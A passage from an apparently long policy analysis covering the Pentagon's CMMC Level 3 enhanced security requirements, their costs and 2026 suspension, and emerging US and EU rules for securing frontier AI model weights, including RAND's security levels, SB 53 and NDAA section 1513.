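An agency's selection of requirements matters much more when there are 103 to choose from than when there were 35. In 2019, commenters could at least read the draft's 33 requirements and assume that all of them would apply. A contractor that prepared for the full 2026 list would waste a great deal of money, because no agency is likely to ask for all of it, but one that waits for the agency's selection may not have enough time to comply. SP 800-172 has become a catalog from which agencies build their own top tiers,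 and a longer catalog makes it harder for a company to predict which requirements it will have to meet.

Wiley advised contractors to plan for the new requirements before they appear in contracts. It also reported that, in its experience, some agencies had aggressively labeled information as CUI, and that a contractor has to follow the label if the agency refuses to change it. Over-labeling does not by itself trigger the enhanced requirements. But an agency that labels too much information as CUI might well designate too many programs, and Revision 3 gives contractors no way to challenge either decision.

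Two editions are also in use for now. The Pentagon's CMMC Level 3 is still based on the February 2021 text, and the department has said it will update its requirements through further rulemaking. Any other agency can put Revision 3 into a contract immediately. A company that builds equipment for both the Navy and the Department of Energy could therefore have to meet the 2021 requirements for one and the 2026 requirements for the other, possibly on the same protected network.

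## How the Pentagon put the top tier into contracts, 2020 to 2026

The Pentagon chose its own list of enhanced requirements, filled in most of the blanks in them, and made the list Level 3, the top level of CMMC, its certification program for contractors. This answered several questions that commenters raised in 2019, because contractors could now read a fixed list and see in each solicitation whether it applied. But the Pentagon suspended Level 3 in July 2026, and there appears to be no public record of a contract that required it.

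### From five levels to three

The Department announced CMMC in 2019 because it no longer wanted to rely on contractors' own statements that they met SP 800-171. Version 1.0, released in January 2020, had five levels. Levels 4 and 5 were meant for companies that faced the APT. They included 15 requirements from NIST's 2019 draft (11 at Level 4 and four at Level 5) and 26 practices from other sources. NIST had not yet revised the draft in response to the comments, and industry still disputed it.

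*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department of Defense rule that set up the current program, describes its slow development. An interim rule took effect on 30 November 2020 with a five-year phase-in. It drew about 750 comments, and the Department began an internal review in March 2021. In November 2021 the Department announced a simpler program with three levels. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for routine contract information, Level 2 covers the 110 baseline requirements, and Level 3 replaced the old Levels 4 and 5. The Department also dropped the practices it had added itself, so that contractors would have to follow only NIST's lists.

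The Department needed one rule to define the program and another to put it into contracts. The program rule took effect on 16 December 2024. The contract rule was not ready when the phase-in period of the 2020 interim rule was about to end, so the Department postponed a compliance date of 1 October 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020*). The contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025, more than six years after NIST published the first draft of SP 800-171B.

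The Department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, a year apart. Self-assessments came first, and independent assessments for Level 2 were due in November 2026. KPMG's client alert *DoD Final Rule on CMMC Contract Requirements* (2025) puts the planned start of Level 3 in November 2027, 24 months after the start of the first phase. According to Skadden's *DoD Finalizes DFARS Cybersecurity Certification Rule* (2025), CMMC would apply from November 2028 to any contract that involves CUI or routine contract information, except purchases of off-the-shelf goods.

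### The 24 requirements and the 11 left out

SP 800-172 has 35 enhanced requirements, and the program rule adopts 24 of them for Level 3.

| Area | Required at Level 3 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Access only from the organization's own devices; secure transfer between security domains | Two-person approval |
| Training | Awareness of advanced threats; practical exercises | None |
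| Configuration management | Trusted repository; automated detection of misconfigured or unauthorized components; automated inventory | None |
| Identification and authentication | Two-way authentication between machines; blocking of untrusted machines | Automated password management where stronger methods are unavailable |
| Incident response | SOC; response team | None |
| Personnel security | Protecting systems when adverse information about a user emerges | Enhanced screening |
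| Risk assessment | Use of threat intelligence; threat hunting; automated analysis of risks; written rationale for security measures; tests of their effectiveness; monitoring of supply chain risks; a supply chain plan | None |
| Security assessment | Penetration tests | None |
| System and communications protection | Isolation | Diverse components; unpredictability; deception; relocation of systems and data |
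| System and information integrity | Integrity checks on critical software; protection or separation of specialized equipment; use of threat indicators | Monitoring for suspicious behavior; rebuilding from a trusted copy; deleting old CUI; verifying that critical software is correct |

The Department also set the values that NIST had left blank, bringing back some of the numbers from the 2019 draft. The response team must be able to deploy within 24 hours, and penetration tests are required at least once a year. The SOC must operate around the clock, but the Department allows remote and on-call staff, which is close to what many commenters needed in 2019. The isolation requirement keeps NIST's choice between physical and logical separation.

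The omissions closely match ND-ISAC's 2019 objections. Level 3 omits five techniques that ND-ISAC had called ineffective or asked NIST to drop: rebuilding, diverse components, two-person approval, deception and unpredictability. It also omits relocation of systems and data, as well as enhanced screening and the deletion of old CUI, which ND-ISAC had rated low in security value.

But the match does not prove that the comments caused the choice. The Department kept several requirements that ND-ISAC had attacked, including the response team and the rule on device ownership. In announcing the program rule, the Department noted that the rule identifies the 24 requirements but did not explain why the other 11 are absent. Two-person approval, diversity, deception and rebuilding were already missing from the 2020 version of CMMC, which the Department finished about six months after ND-ISAC wrote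 to NIST. The Department may have listened to ND-ISAC, or its own specialists may have reached the same view.

Another possible reason is that an inspector has to mark each requirement as met or not met. This is fairly easy for an annual penetration test but hard for component diversity, because nobody has settled how many kinds of component are enough. Rebuilding would also disrupt factories and laboratories. Neither explanation accounts for leaving out the deletion of old CUI, which is cheap and easy to check. That omission is probably the Department's worst choice.

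### How a company reaches Level 3

According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company seeking Level 3 must first reach Level 2 through an assessment by a private organization authorized by the program, called a C3PAO (CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization). Government inspectors from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, then assess the 24 additional requirements. The law firm Alston & Bird says they also make limited checks of the 110 baseline requirements, which brings the total to 134.

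A company that meets at least 80% of the 24 requirements, or 20 of them, can receive a conditional status and then has 180 days to meet the rest. It cannot postpone certain requirements, including the SOC and the response team. Level 3 status lasts three years. The company must also affirm its compliance every year, according to McDermott's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*.

Government inspectors are a sensible choice for the top tier. Private assessors may be inconsistent, as officials feared in 2018, and a Level 3 inspector has to judge whether analysts are likely to find a careful intruder. Government inspectors may also know from classified reporting what foreign hackers are doing.

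The disadvantage is DIBCAC's limited capacity. The program rule reports that DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities by October 2024, including the Pentagon's major prime contractors. The Department estimated that 1,487 companies would need Level 3. If each had to pass an inspection every three years, DIBCAC would have to complete about 496 a year. Level 3 inspections should be shorter than full ones, because a private assessor has already checked the baseline, but the Department would still need many more inspectors.

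The private assessors are a second bottleneck. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a company that sells compliance software, reports 1,074 Level 2 certifications and 103 authorized assessment organizations as of March 2026. Even if every certified company had been a candidate for Level 3, they could not have filled the 1,487 places.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The program office, the part of the Pentagon that runs a weapons project, decides which level a contract needs, and the contracting officer enters that level in the solicitation. Squire Patton Boggs' *The CMMC DFARS Final Rule Goes Live* reproduces the clause, which offers four choices, from a self-assessment at Level 1 to a government assessment at Level 3. Companies can therefore see before bidding whether the contract includes the enhanced requirements, as Wakimoto and COGR had asked in 2019.

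A Department memorandum of January 2025 gave program offices three grounds for choosing Level 3:

- The CUI concerns a breakthrough, unique or advanced technology.
- A large amount of CUI is collected in a single system or computing environment.
- An attack on a single system or environment would create vulnerabilities across much of the Department.

These criteria are much more useful than the 2019 draft's term "critical program". If the pump for the new submarine uses a novel design that makes it quieter, the contract qualifies under the first criterion, while the nine contracts for ordinary pumps do not. A company that manages the networks of 200 defense suppliers could qualify under the third. A bearing used in forty kinds of vehicle probably does not qualify, because stealing its drawings would not give an attacker a way into anything else.

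The second ground addresses files that become more sensitive in combination, as in the 2018 submarine theft, but the program office may not know that it applies. If ten offices each send a company a modest number of drawings, the company may hold a large collection that no single office can see, and each office would have reason to choose Level 2. Someone who can see all of a company's contracts would have to make the designation, but the clause leaves it to the office that runs one of them.

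"Advanced technology" is also a loose term, since most program managers would call their own project advanced. A manager who chooses Level 2 may be blamed for a later theft, while contractors bear most of the immediate burden of Level 3. But requiring Level 3 reduces the number of companies that can bid, which gives managers a reason to be careful about requiring it.

The clause also requires the level before the award, so a losing bidder still pays to prepare, at a cost the Department now put at $2.7 million for a small company. Pillsbury reports that in the third phase the Department could delay Level 3 until an option period, an extension the government may buy after the original contract term, in which case only the winner would have to build the network.

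### What suppliers have to meet

CMMC requirements apply to subcontractors at every tier that handle CUI or routine contract information, but Level 3 does not automatically pass down to them. Under the program rule, a subcontractor that handles CUI on a Level 3 contract needs at least Level 2 with an independent assessment.

This reduces the risk of automatic flow-down that Hadeka and colleagues saw in 2019. If a submarine builder has 100 suppliers that handle CUI, a Level 3 contract does not automatically require all 100 to meet Level 3. At $2.7 million per small supplier, that avoids up to $270 million in costs.

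The drawback of this choice is that attackers may target suppliers instead, as Arrington had warned in 2019. If the submarine builder meets Level 3 and sends the complete pump drawings to a 30-person firm at Level 2, an attacker can get them from the smaller firm without facing threat hunters. The government can require Level 3 from a particular supplier, and it should when that supplier receives the information that made the main contract sensitive. Sending each supplier less information is cheaper, but it does not always work. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that engineering drawings cannot be redacted without losing details that suppliers need to do the work.

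Prime contractors can also ask for more than the government does. Skadden notes that they must check a subcontractor's status before awarding work, which gives them a reason to insist on certification early. Secureframe reports that in April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers to send proof by 30 July of any certification their work required, more than three months before independent assessments were due to become a regular contract term. These demands have concerned Level 2, but the Department's minimum would not stop a prime contractor from demanding Level 3, and a cautious one might do so to avoid blame.

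### From 80 companies to 1,487

In the program rule, the Pentagon expected 1,487 entities to need Level 3, 1,327 of them small and 160 larger. It estimated that meeting the 24 requirements would cost a small entity $2.7 million at first and $490,000 a year to maintain. For a larger entity, it estimated $21.1 million at first and $4.12 million a year.

The table sets these figures beside the Pentagon's 2019 estimate. The totals and averages for 2024 are products of the Department's figures.

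| | 2019 estimate | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 80 | 1,487 |
| Enhanced requirements | 33 | 24 |
| Total cost | $66 million | About $7 billion at first, then $1.3 billion a year |
| Average per company | $825,000 | About $4.7 million at first, then $880,000 a year |

The first-time total is about 105 times the 2019 figure. The number of companies grew almost 19-fold, and the average cost grew almost sixfold.

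The two counts cover slightly different groups. The 2019 figure seems to describe contractors on particular critical programs that the Pentagon already had in mind. The later count describes a permanent certification program, in which companies from many programs accumulate over several years. It can also include companies that do not work on a critical program, for reasons such as holding large collections of CUI. Companies must qualify before they can win a Level 3 contract, so a realistic count may also include some that do not have one.

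The increase in cost per company is harder to explain, because the requirements had become easier. The Department had dropped 11 of them, allowed logical isolation and accepted on-call staff in the security operations center. At the 2019 rate of $2,000 to $4,000 per endpoint, $2.7 million would pay for 675 to 1,350 endpoints, so a "small" entity in the 2024 estimate would have had about as many endpoints as the largest companies in the 2019 estimate. Either the Department based its 2024 estimate on much larger networks, or it had decided the 2019 rate was far too low.

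Both are probably true to some extent. If the 20 largest companies of 2019 had paid the 2024 price for larger entities and the other 60 had paid the price for small ones, the total would have been $584 million, nearly nine times the original figure. CTIA's complaint that the Pentagon had underestimated the costs now looks justified. COGR's report of a university that expected to spend $1 million to $3 million a year also looks justified, since that range falls between the Department's yearly figures for small and larger entities.

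The Department's yearly estimate also leaves little room for an in-house SOC. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours would take 86% of the $490,000 it allowed a small company for all 24 requirements, so the Department must have expected small companies to use on-call staff or an outside firm.

Even at the higher count, fewer than one in 200 of the contractors and subcontractors affected by the contract rule would need Level 3. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* gives the Department's estimate of the total affected as more than 337,000. But Level 3 had become expensive enough that it was no longer obviously worth the money. If preventing a theft is worth $300 million, the stand-in used earlier for the 2018 submarine case, Level 3 would have to prevent about 23 thefts to cover its first-time costs and four or five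 more each year to cover the rest. As in 2019, nobody knew how many it would prevent.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended the next phase of CMMC and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said CMMC was "creating prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

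The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, attached to her memorandum, did more than delay Level 2 assessments. During the suspension, program managers may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2 and may not designate Level 3. They must also remove Level 3 from open solicitations, and contracting officers must remove it from existing contracts at the next option period or routine modification.

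The instructions do not name any contract that had required Level 3. The Secureframe log describes the CMMC requirements in Navy, Air Force and Army Corps of Engineers solicitations through March 2026 as covering Levels 1 and 2. A program office could have required Level 3 in the first phase, and one may have done so unnoticed. If none did, no contractor has yet had to meet Level 3 to win work.

A memorandum of 3 September made the suspension binding on contracting officers, which makes it harder to reverse, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, lists a narrower restart of independent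 assessments among the options. The Department had approved none of the options by 30 October. The pause was still in force when the House subcommittee met on 18 November.

The Department's stated reasons have little to do with Level 3. It complained that independent assessments cost small businesses too much and that there were too few private assessors, but government inspectors assess Level 3 at no charge to contractors. However, a company needs an independent Level 2 assessment before it can apply for Level 3, so the Department could not easily keep Level 3 while dropping the Level 2 assessment. It could have avoided this problem by letting DIBCAC inspect all 134 requirements at the few most important companies, although that would have worsened the shortage of government inspectors.

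The enhanced requirements are still available. The instructions allow program managers to ask for additional protections within the law, and the Department will continue "select Government-led assessments." The Navy could still write threat hunting and isolation into the submarine pump contract and send inspectors to check, but it would have to do so contract by contract, without the common list or the routine inspections.

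Without independent checks, the Department depends more on contractors' own scores. In June 2026 Logzone, an Alabama contractor, paid about $507,000 to settle allegations that it had not met the security terms of two Navy contracts. Logzone had given itself a nearly perfect score, Washington Technology reported. DIBCAC's inspectors scored it at minus 170, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. Only the inspection revealed the gap, though one case does not show how common such gaps are.

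### What contractors ask for now

The review drew more than 1,100 responses. Davies said more than half of respondents favored a pause and some reform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Most of the published argument concerns the baseline and its assessment. Hardly anybody has discussed Level 3, probably because few companies expected to need it and none had gone through it as a condition of a contract.

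The size of the burden is disputed. The Department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs an independent assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The difference of about $205,000 is a better measure of what the independent assessment adds, since both businesses must implement the same 110 requirements. Hive Systems, citing a Federal News Network investigation, wrote that respondents often pointed to software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and doubt about what information needed protection. Cancelling the independent assessment would not remove those expenses.

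Davies also objected that a certificate records only a company's state on one day. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. The point is fair, but it supports several of the Level 3 requirements, because threat hunting, annual penetration tests and a working SOC test a company repeatedly or continuously and look for actual intruders. Her more specific objection was that CMMC had not addressed how to make a factory's production line resilient. Level 3 does require companies to protect production equipment or put it on separate networks, but the program was built around the theft of drawings, which is a different kind of harm from stopping production.

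The strongest agreement is about the marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Small Business Administration's advocacy office called uncertainty over CUI the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses, according to Secureframe. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment. He told the House subcommittee that the threat was real and that the Pentagon should "aim the bar at the information that matters". Luddy had told the Senate much the same in March 2019.

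Lattie proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work on sensitive files without building their own systems, and another witness supported the idea. This could help more at Level 3 than at Level 2. By the Department's figures, ten small suppliers would together spend $27 million up front to build their own Level 3 networks, while one larger company would spend $21.1 million on a network that might serve them all. Giddens thought the approach would limit what companies keep, although machinists would still need some printed drawings on the shop floor. A shared environment would also put many suppliers' files in one place, which would make it a more valuable target and give the Department a clear reason to designate it for Level 3.

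Not everyone wants a weaker program. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, asked the Department to improve how it runs CMMC without postponing or weakening the requirements. The Cyber AB, which oversees the private assessors and has an interest in their work, defended the use of private firms but accepted cuts to duplicate paperwork. Universities asked for flexible requirements and more access to the Department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

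Many companies have continued their CMMC efforts despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported that 78.2% of respondents to a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm that sells CMMC assessments, were still working toward certification or already had Level 2. Redspin's respondents may be keener on certification than the average supplier. The answers about prime contractors are more informative. Only 23.3% of the primes said they were relaxing requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided. Primes may therefore still require a certificate from suppliers even though the government has stopped asking for one.

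## Rules that already single out a few AI developers, 2024 to 2026

While the Pentagon built CMMC and then suspended part of it, the European Union, three US states and Congress made rules for a much smaller group, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The rules apply to companies based on computing power, revenue or a government contract. Most require a developer to describe its security, but almost none require it to reach a level set by someone else, as CMMC Level 3 did.

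### Why model weights resemble a high value asset

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive them, so the developer can refuse a dangerous request or close an account. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers and try to train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copy.

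The theft could also be quick. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte, less than twice what Chinese hackers took from the Navy's contractor in 2018. Copying it at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, would take about 22 hours.

AI model weights fit one part of the White House budget office's 2018 definition of a high value asset, the part about information of high value to the government or its adversaries. But the definition covers only federal information and federal systems, and the weights belong to companies. The Navy could set terms for submarine drawings because it had supplied them or paid for them. To make a developer protect its own weights, a government needs a law, a contract or the developer's consent, and governments have tried all three.

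### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level describes the attackers a system should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
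| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

NIST's single category for state hackers, the advanced persistent threat, covers attackers at both SL4 and SL5, though those at SL5 have a hundred times as much money. A developer that promises protection "against state actors" is therefore being vague unless it names the level.

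A RAND report identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also recommended preliminary benchmarks for every security level.

NIST's SP 800-172 lists measures, and an inspector can check most of them. RAND's levels describe a result, which is closer to what a government wants but much harder to verify. Testing for SL5 would require a team about as good as the best state hackers, and few people outside intelligence agencies could assemble one. Any official rule that used the levels would probably have to turn them into a list of measures.

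Later work has tried to write that list. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, presents the first revision of a standard for data centers that could plausibly withstand top-priority state operations. Its premise is that AI data centers need their own standard, one that developers can update and that doesn't slow their work too much. RAND has also extended the five levels to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded data centers, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

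The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, said that even some model weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. NIST's rule on device ownership addressed the same weakness in 2019.

In December 2023, when RAND had published only an interim version of the report, its lead author, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). His estimate was close, since in June 2026 a presidential order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

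### Computing power and revenue as triggers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach that number in under 12 days. The law puts most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*).

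A company can tell for itself whether it meets these tests. Contractors in 2019 had no such way to know whether the term "critical program" applied to them. But the tests measure a company's size and effort, not how dangerous its models are or how much a foreign state would want them. As training methods improve, a new model below the thresholds may be more capable than an older one above them.

The revenue test is also an odd way to choose whose weights need protection. A startup that spends $2 billion a year on training and sells nothing would fall outside the large tier, although its weights might be worth as much to a thief as those of a company with many customers. The test makes no difference for Google or Meta, because their advertising revenue is many times the threshold.

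SB 53 does not name the companies it covers. Secure Privacy gives Anthropic and OpenAI as examples, and Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify too. Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have the revenue and would also qualify if they trained a large enough model. A reasonable estimate is therefore five to ten companies, compared with the 1,487 that the Pentagon expected to need CMMC Level 3.

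| Rule | Trigger | Security duty | Who checks | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Attorney general, after the fact | Probably five to ten |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same | Describe | A new state office | Much the same group |
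| Illinois' SB 315 (from January 2027) | More than $500 million in revenue, for frontier developers | Adopt safeguards against theft and tampering | Independent auditors every year from 2028 | Much the same group |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (2025) | 10^25 operations | Reach an "adequate" level, against attackers the company names | The EU's AI Office | Perhaps ten to 15 |
| Section 1513 (enacted December 2025) | A Pentagon contract for AI | Reach the level the Pentagon sets | Not yet decided | Unknown |

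The numbers of companies in the table are estimates.

### What California's law requires

California's AI safety law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. The framework must cover cybersecurity protections for unreleased model weights, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. This seems to include the weights of models that customers already use online, since the company has released access but not the weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that these developers must send a state agency assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Fines run up to $1 million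 per violation, according to CIO Dive.

None of these rules sets a minimum level of security. A developer that promises to protect its weights against foreign states and fails may have broken the law, even if its weights are safer than those of a developer that promised to protect them only against criminals and did so. A cautious legal department would therefore promise as little security as it could without embarrassing the company.

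SB 53 leaves another gap in incident reporting because it counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, that would not meet the definition. Pentagon contractors have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) confirms that this duty remained in force after the suspension of July 2026.

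Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how well the state can check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. According to the report, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

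The critics are more convincing about weights. Outside researchers can question a model to find out whether it gives dangerous answers, but they can't see who has access to its weights or whether anybody has copied them. In the defense case, only a government inspection revealed how wrong Logzone's own security score was. California has no comparable inspectors for AI developers, and the Carnegie report agrees that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

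### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. It uses the same revenue figure and relies on the same kind of published framework, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives January 2027 as the act's start date.

Illinois has gone further than requiring developers to describe their safeguards. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, a week before the Pentagon suspended CMMC's independent assessments. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, writes that the act requires covered developers to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorized access. Tam reports that independent auditors will also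 have to check compliance every year from 2028.

The audits are the most important difference, but their value depends on the standard the auditor uses. If a company has set its own target at roughly RAND's SL2, an auditor can confirm that the company meets it but has little basis for objecting that a state could still steal the weights. Under CMMC, by contrast, a private assessor checks every company against the same 110 requirements.

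The EU comes closest to setting a security level for developers that don't sell to the government. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses this risk. Because "adequate" is vague, the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that helps companies show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

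The code requires a company to set a security goal that names the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. The company must then meet the goal with measures listed in an appendix or others that achieve the same end. Unlike SB 53, the code thus sets a minimum, but each company judges whether it should also expect attacks by states.

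The code also sensibly exempts companies from protecting a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so its owner can spend the money on guarding something more valuable. NIST's requirements have no such exemption, so old controlled information has to stay protected until the contractor deletes it or the government releases it.

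The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's fine for one violation.

### Section 1513

The closest link between the defense case and AI developers is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual US defense policy law, which Congress enacted on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", to require contractors to follow the framework.

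Section 1513 requires the framework, to the maximum extent feasible, to draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-171 and SP 800-172, and to extend or augment existing programs such as CMMC. The framework covers any company under contract to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system for the Pentagon, regardless of its revenue or how much computing power it uses.

Congress required security in proportion to the harm that theft of or tampering with the technology would cause, but did not create numbered tiers. It told the Pentagon to give priority to the most capable systems that hackers are likely to want. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are government systems used for intelligence, command of military forces, weapons and classified information. The top of the framework should therefore be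 well above the 110 baseline requirements and probably above CMMC Level 3, which protects unclassified information. The Pentagon decides how similar the protection must be.

The most important change is in what the rule protects. SP 800-172 covers only CUI, while section 1513 covers the AI system that the Pentagon buys and all its associated components, including source code, model weights, training methods and training data. If a developer sells the Pentagon access to a commercial model that contains no government information, section 1513 would protect the model's weights, but CMMC would not.

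An AI developer may sell the Pentagon the same model that it sells to millions of other people, which makes it much harder to limit the cost of security by separating sensitive work from the rest. The pump maker with one submarine contract could move 12 employees onto their own network. If the AI developer put the Pentagon's copy in a guarded data center, a thief would take the identical commercial copy instead. To protect the weights, the developer has to secure every copy, along with the staff and software that can reach them. If the Pentagon buys a model with its own training, that copy is worth guarding separately, although most of its value may still come from the commercial model underneath.

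Congress also tried to limit the burden. The requirements must, as far as practicable, be narrow and match what each contractor does. For example, a company that only hosts a finished model should not have to secure training data it has never held. The Pentagon must also weigh benefits against costs, including slower AI development. Its 2019 estimate did not make that comparison. Where feasible, extra requirements should suit all the Pentagon's software, with special parts for highly capable AI.

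Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or for the contract requirements. The only firm date was 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon's progress report to Congress was due. No framework, proposed contract rule or progress report appears to have been published. Crowell & Moring also noted that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense law and took years to finish. Its contract rule took effect almost six years after that law. At the same pace, section 1513 would reach contracts in late 2031.

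The suspension of CMMC makes it harder to predict what the Pentagon will do, because Congress told it to build on a program whose upper levels the Pentagon has since suspended. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, had already doubted that security would take priority in the balancing exercise. They cited a January 2026 strategy memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth containing the phrase "speed wins", and they urged Congress to examine the June report closely. They also described a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to make room for rapid adoption of the newest models.

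Section 1513 does not depend on CMMC's private assessors, however. The Pentagon could write requirements for the most capable models and have government inspectors check the developers that supply them. There are perhaps five or six such developers, so this would take a tiny part of the inspection capacity that Level 3 would have needed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two related provisions. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI systems that the Pentagon uses. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA guidance directly addresses the SL4 and SL5 attackers, but developers would have to follow it only if a contract or a law adopted it.

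A civilian contract clause for purchases of language models has a different kind of trigger. It applies when government data goes into or comes out of the model, and a reseller can be responsible even if another company controls the model. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has had the clause since 19 October 2026, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes it. The clause can cover hundreds of small suppliers, and it protects the government's data rather than the developer's weights.

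### A classified threshold

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to models based on their capabilities. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

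Capability is a better measure of danger than computing power or revenue, but a developer has to submit its model to learn where the threshold lies. Similarly, a contractor in 2019 had to wait for an agency to say whether its program was critical. The reason for secrecy is stronger for AI models, since hostile states would learn from a published test which abilities worry the NSA.

The order requires the government to protect the model, including from insiders who might misuse it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework built on the order was still unpublished in August. According to the article, the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the 30 days, and might limit access by the developer's own employees. Smaller developers were unsure whether the framework covered them. If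 the report is right, a model gets strong protection for those 30 days, and the developer decides how to protect it before and after.

### What developers have promised

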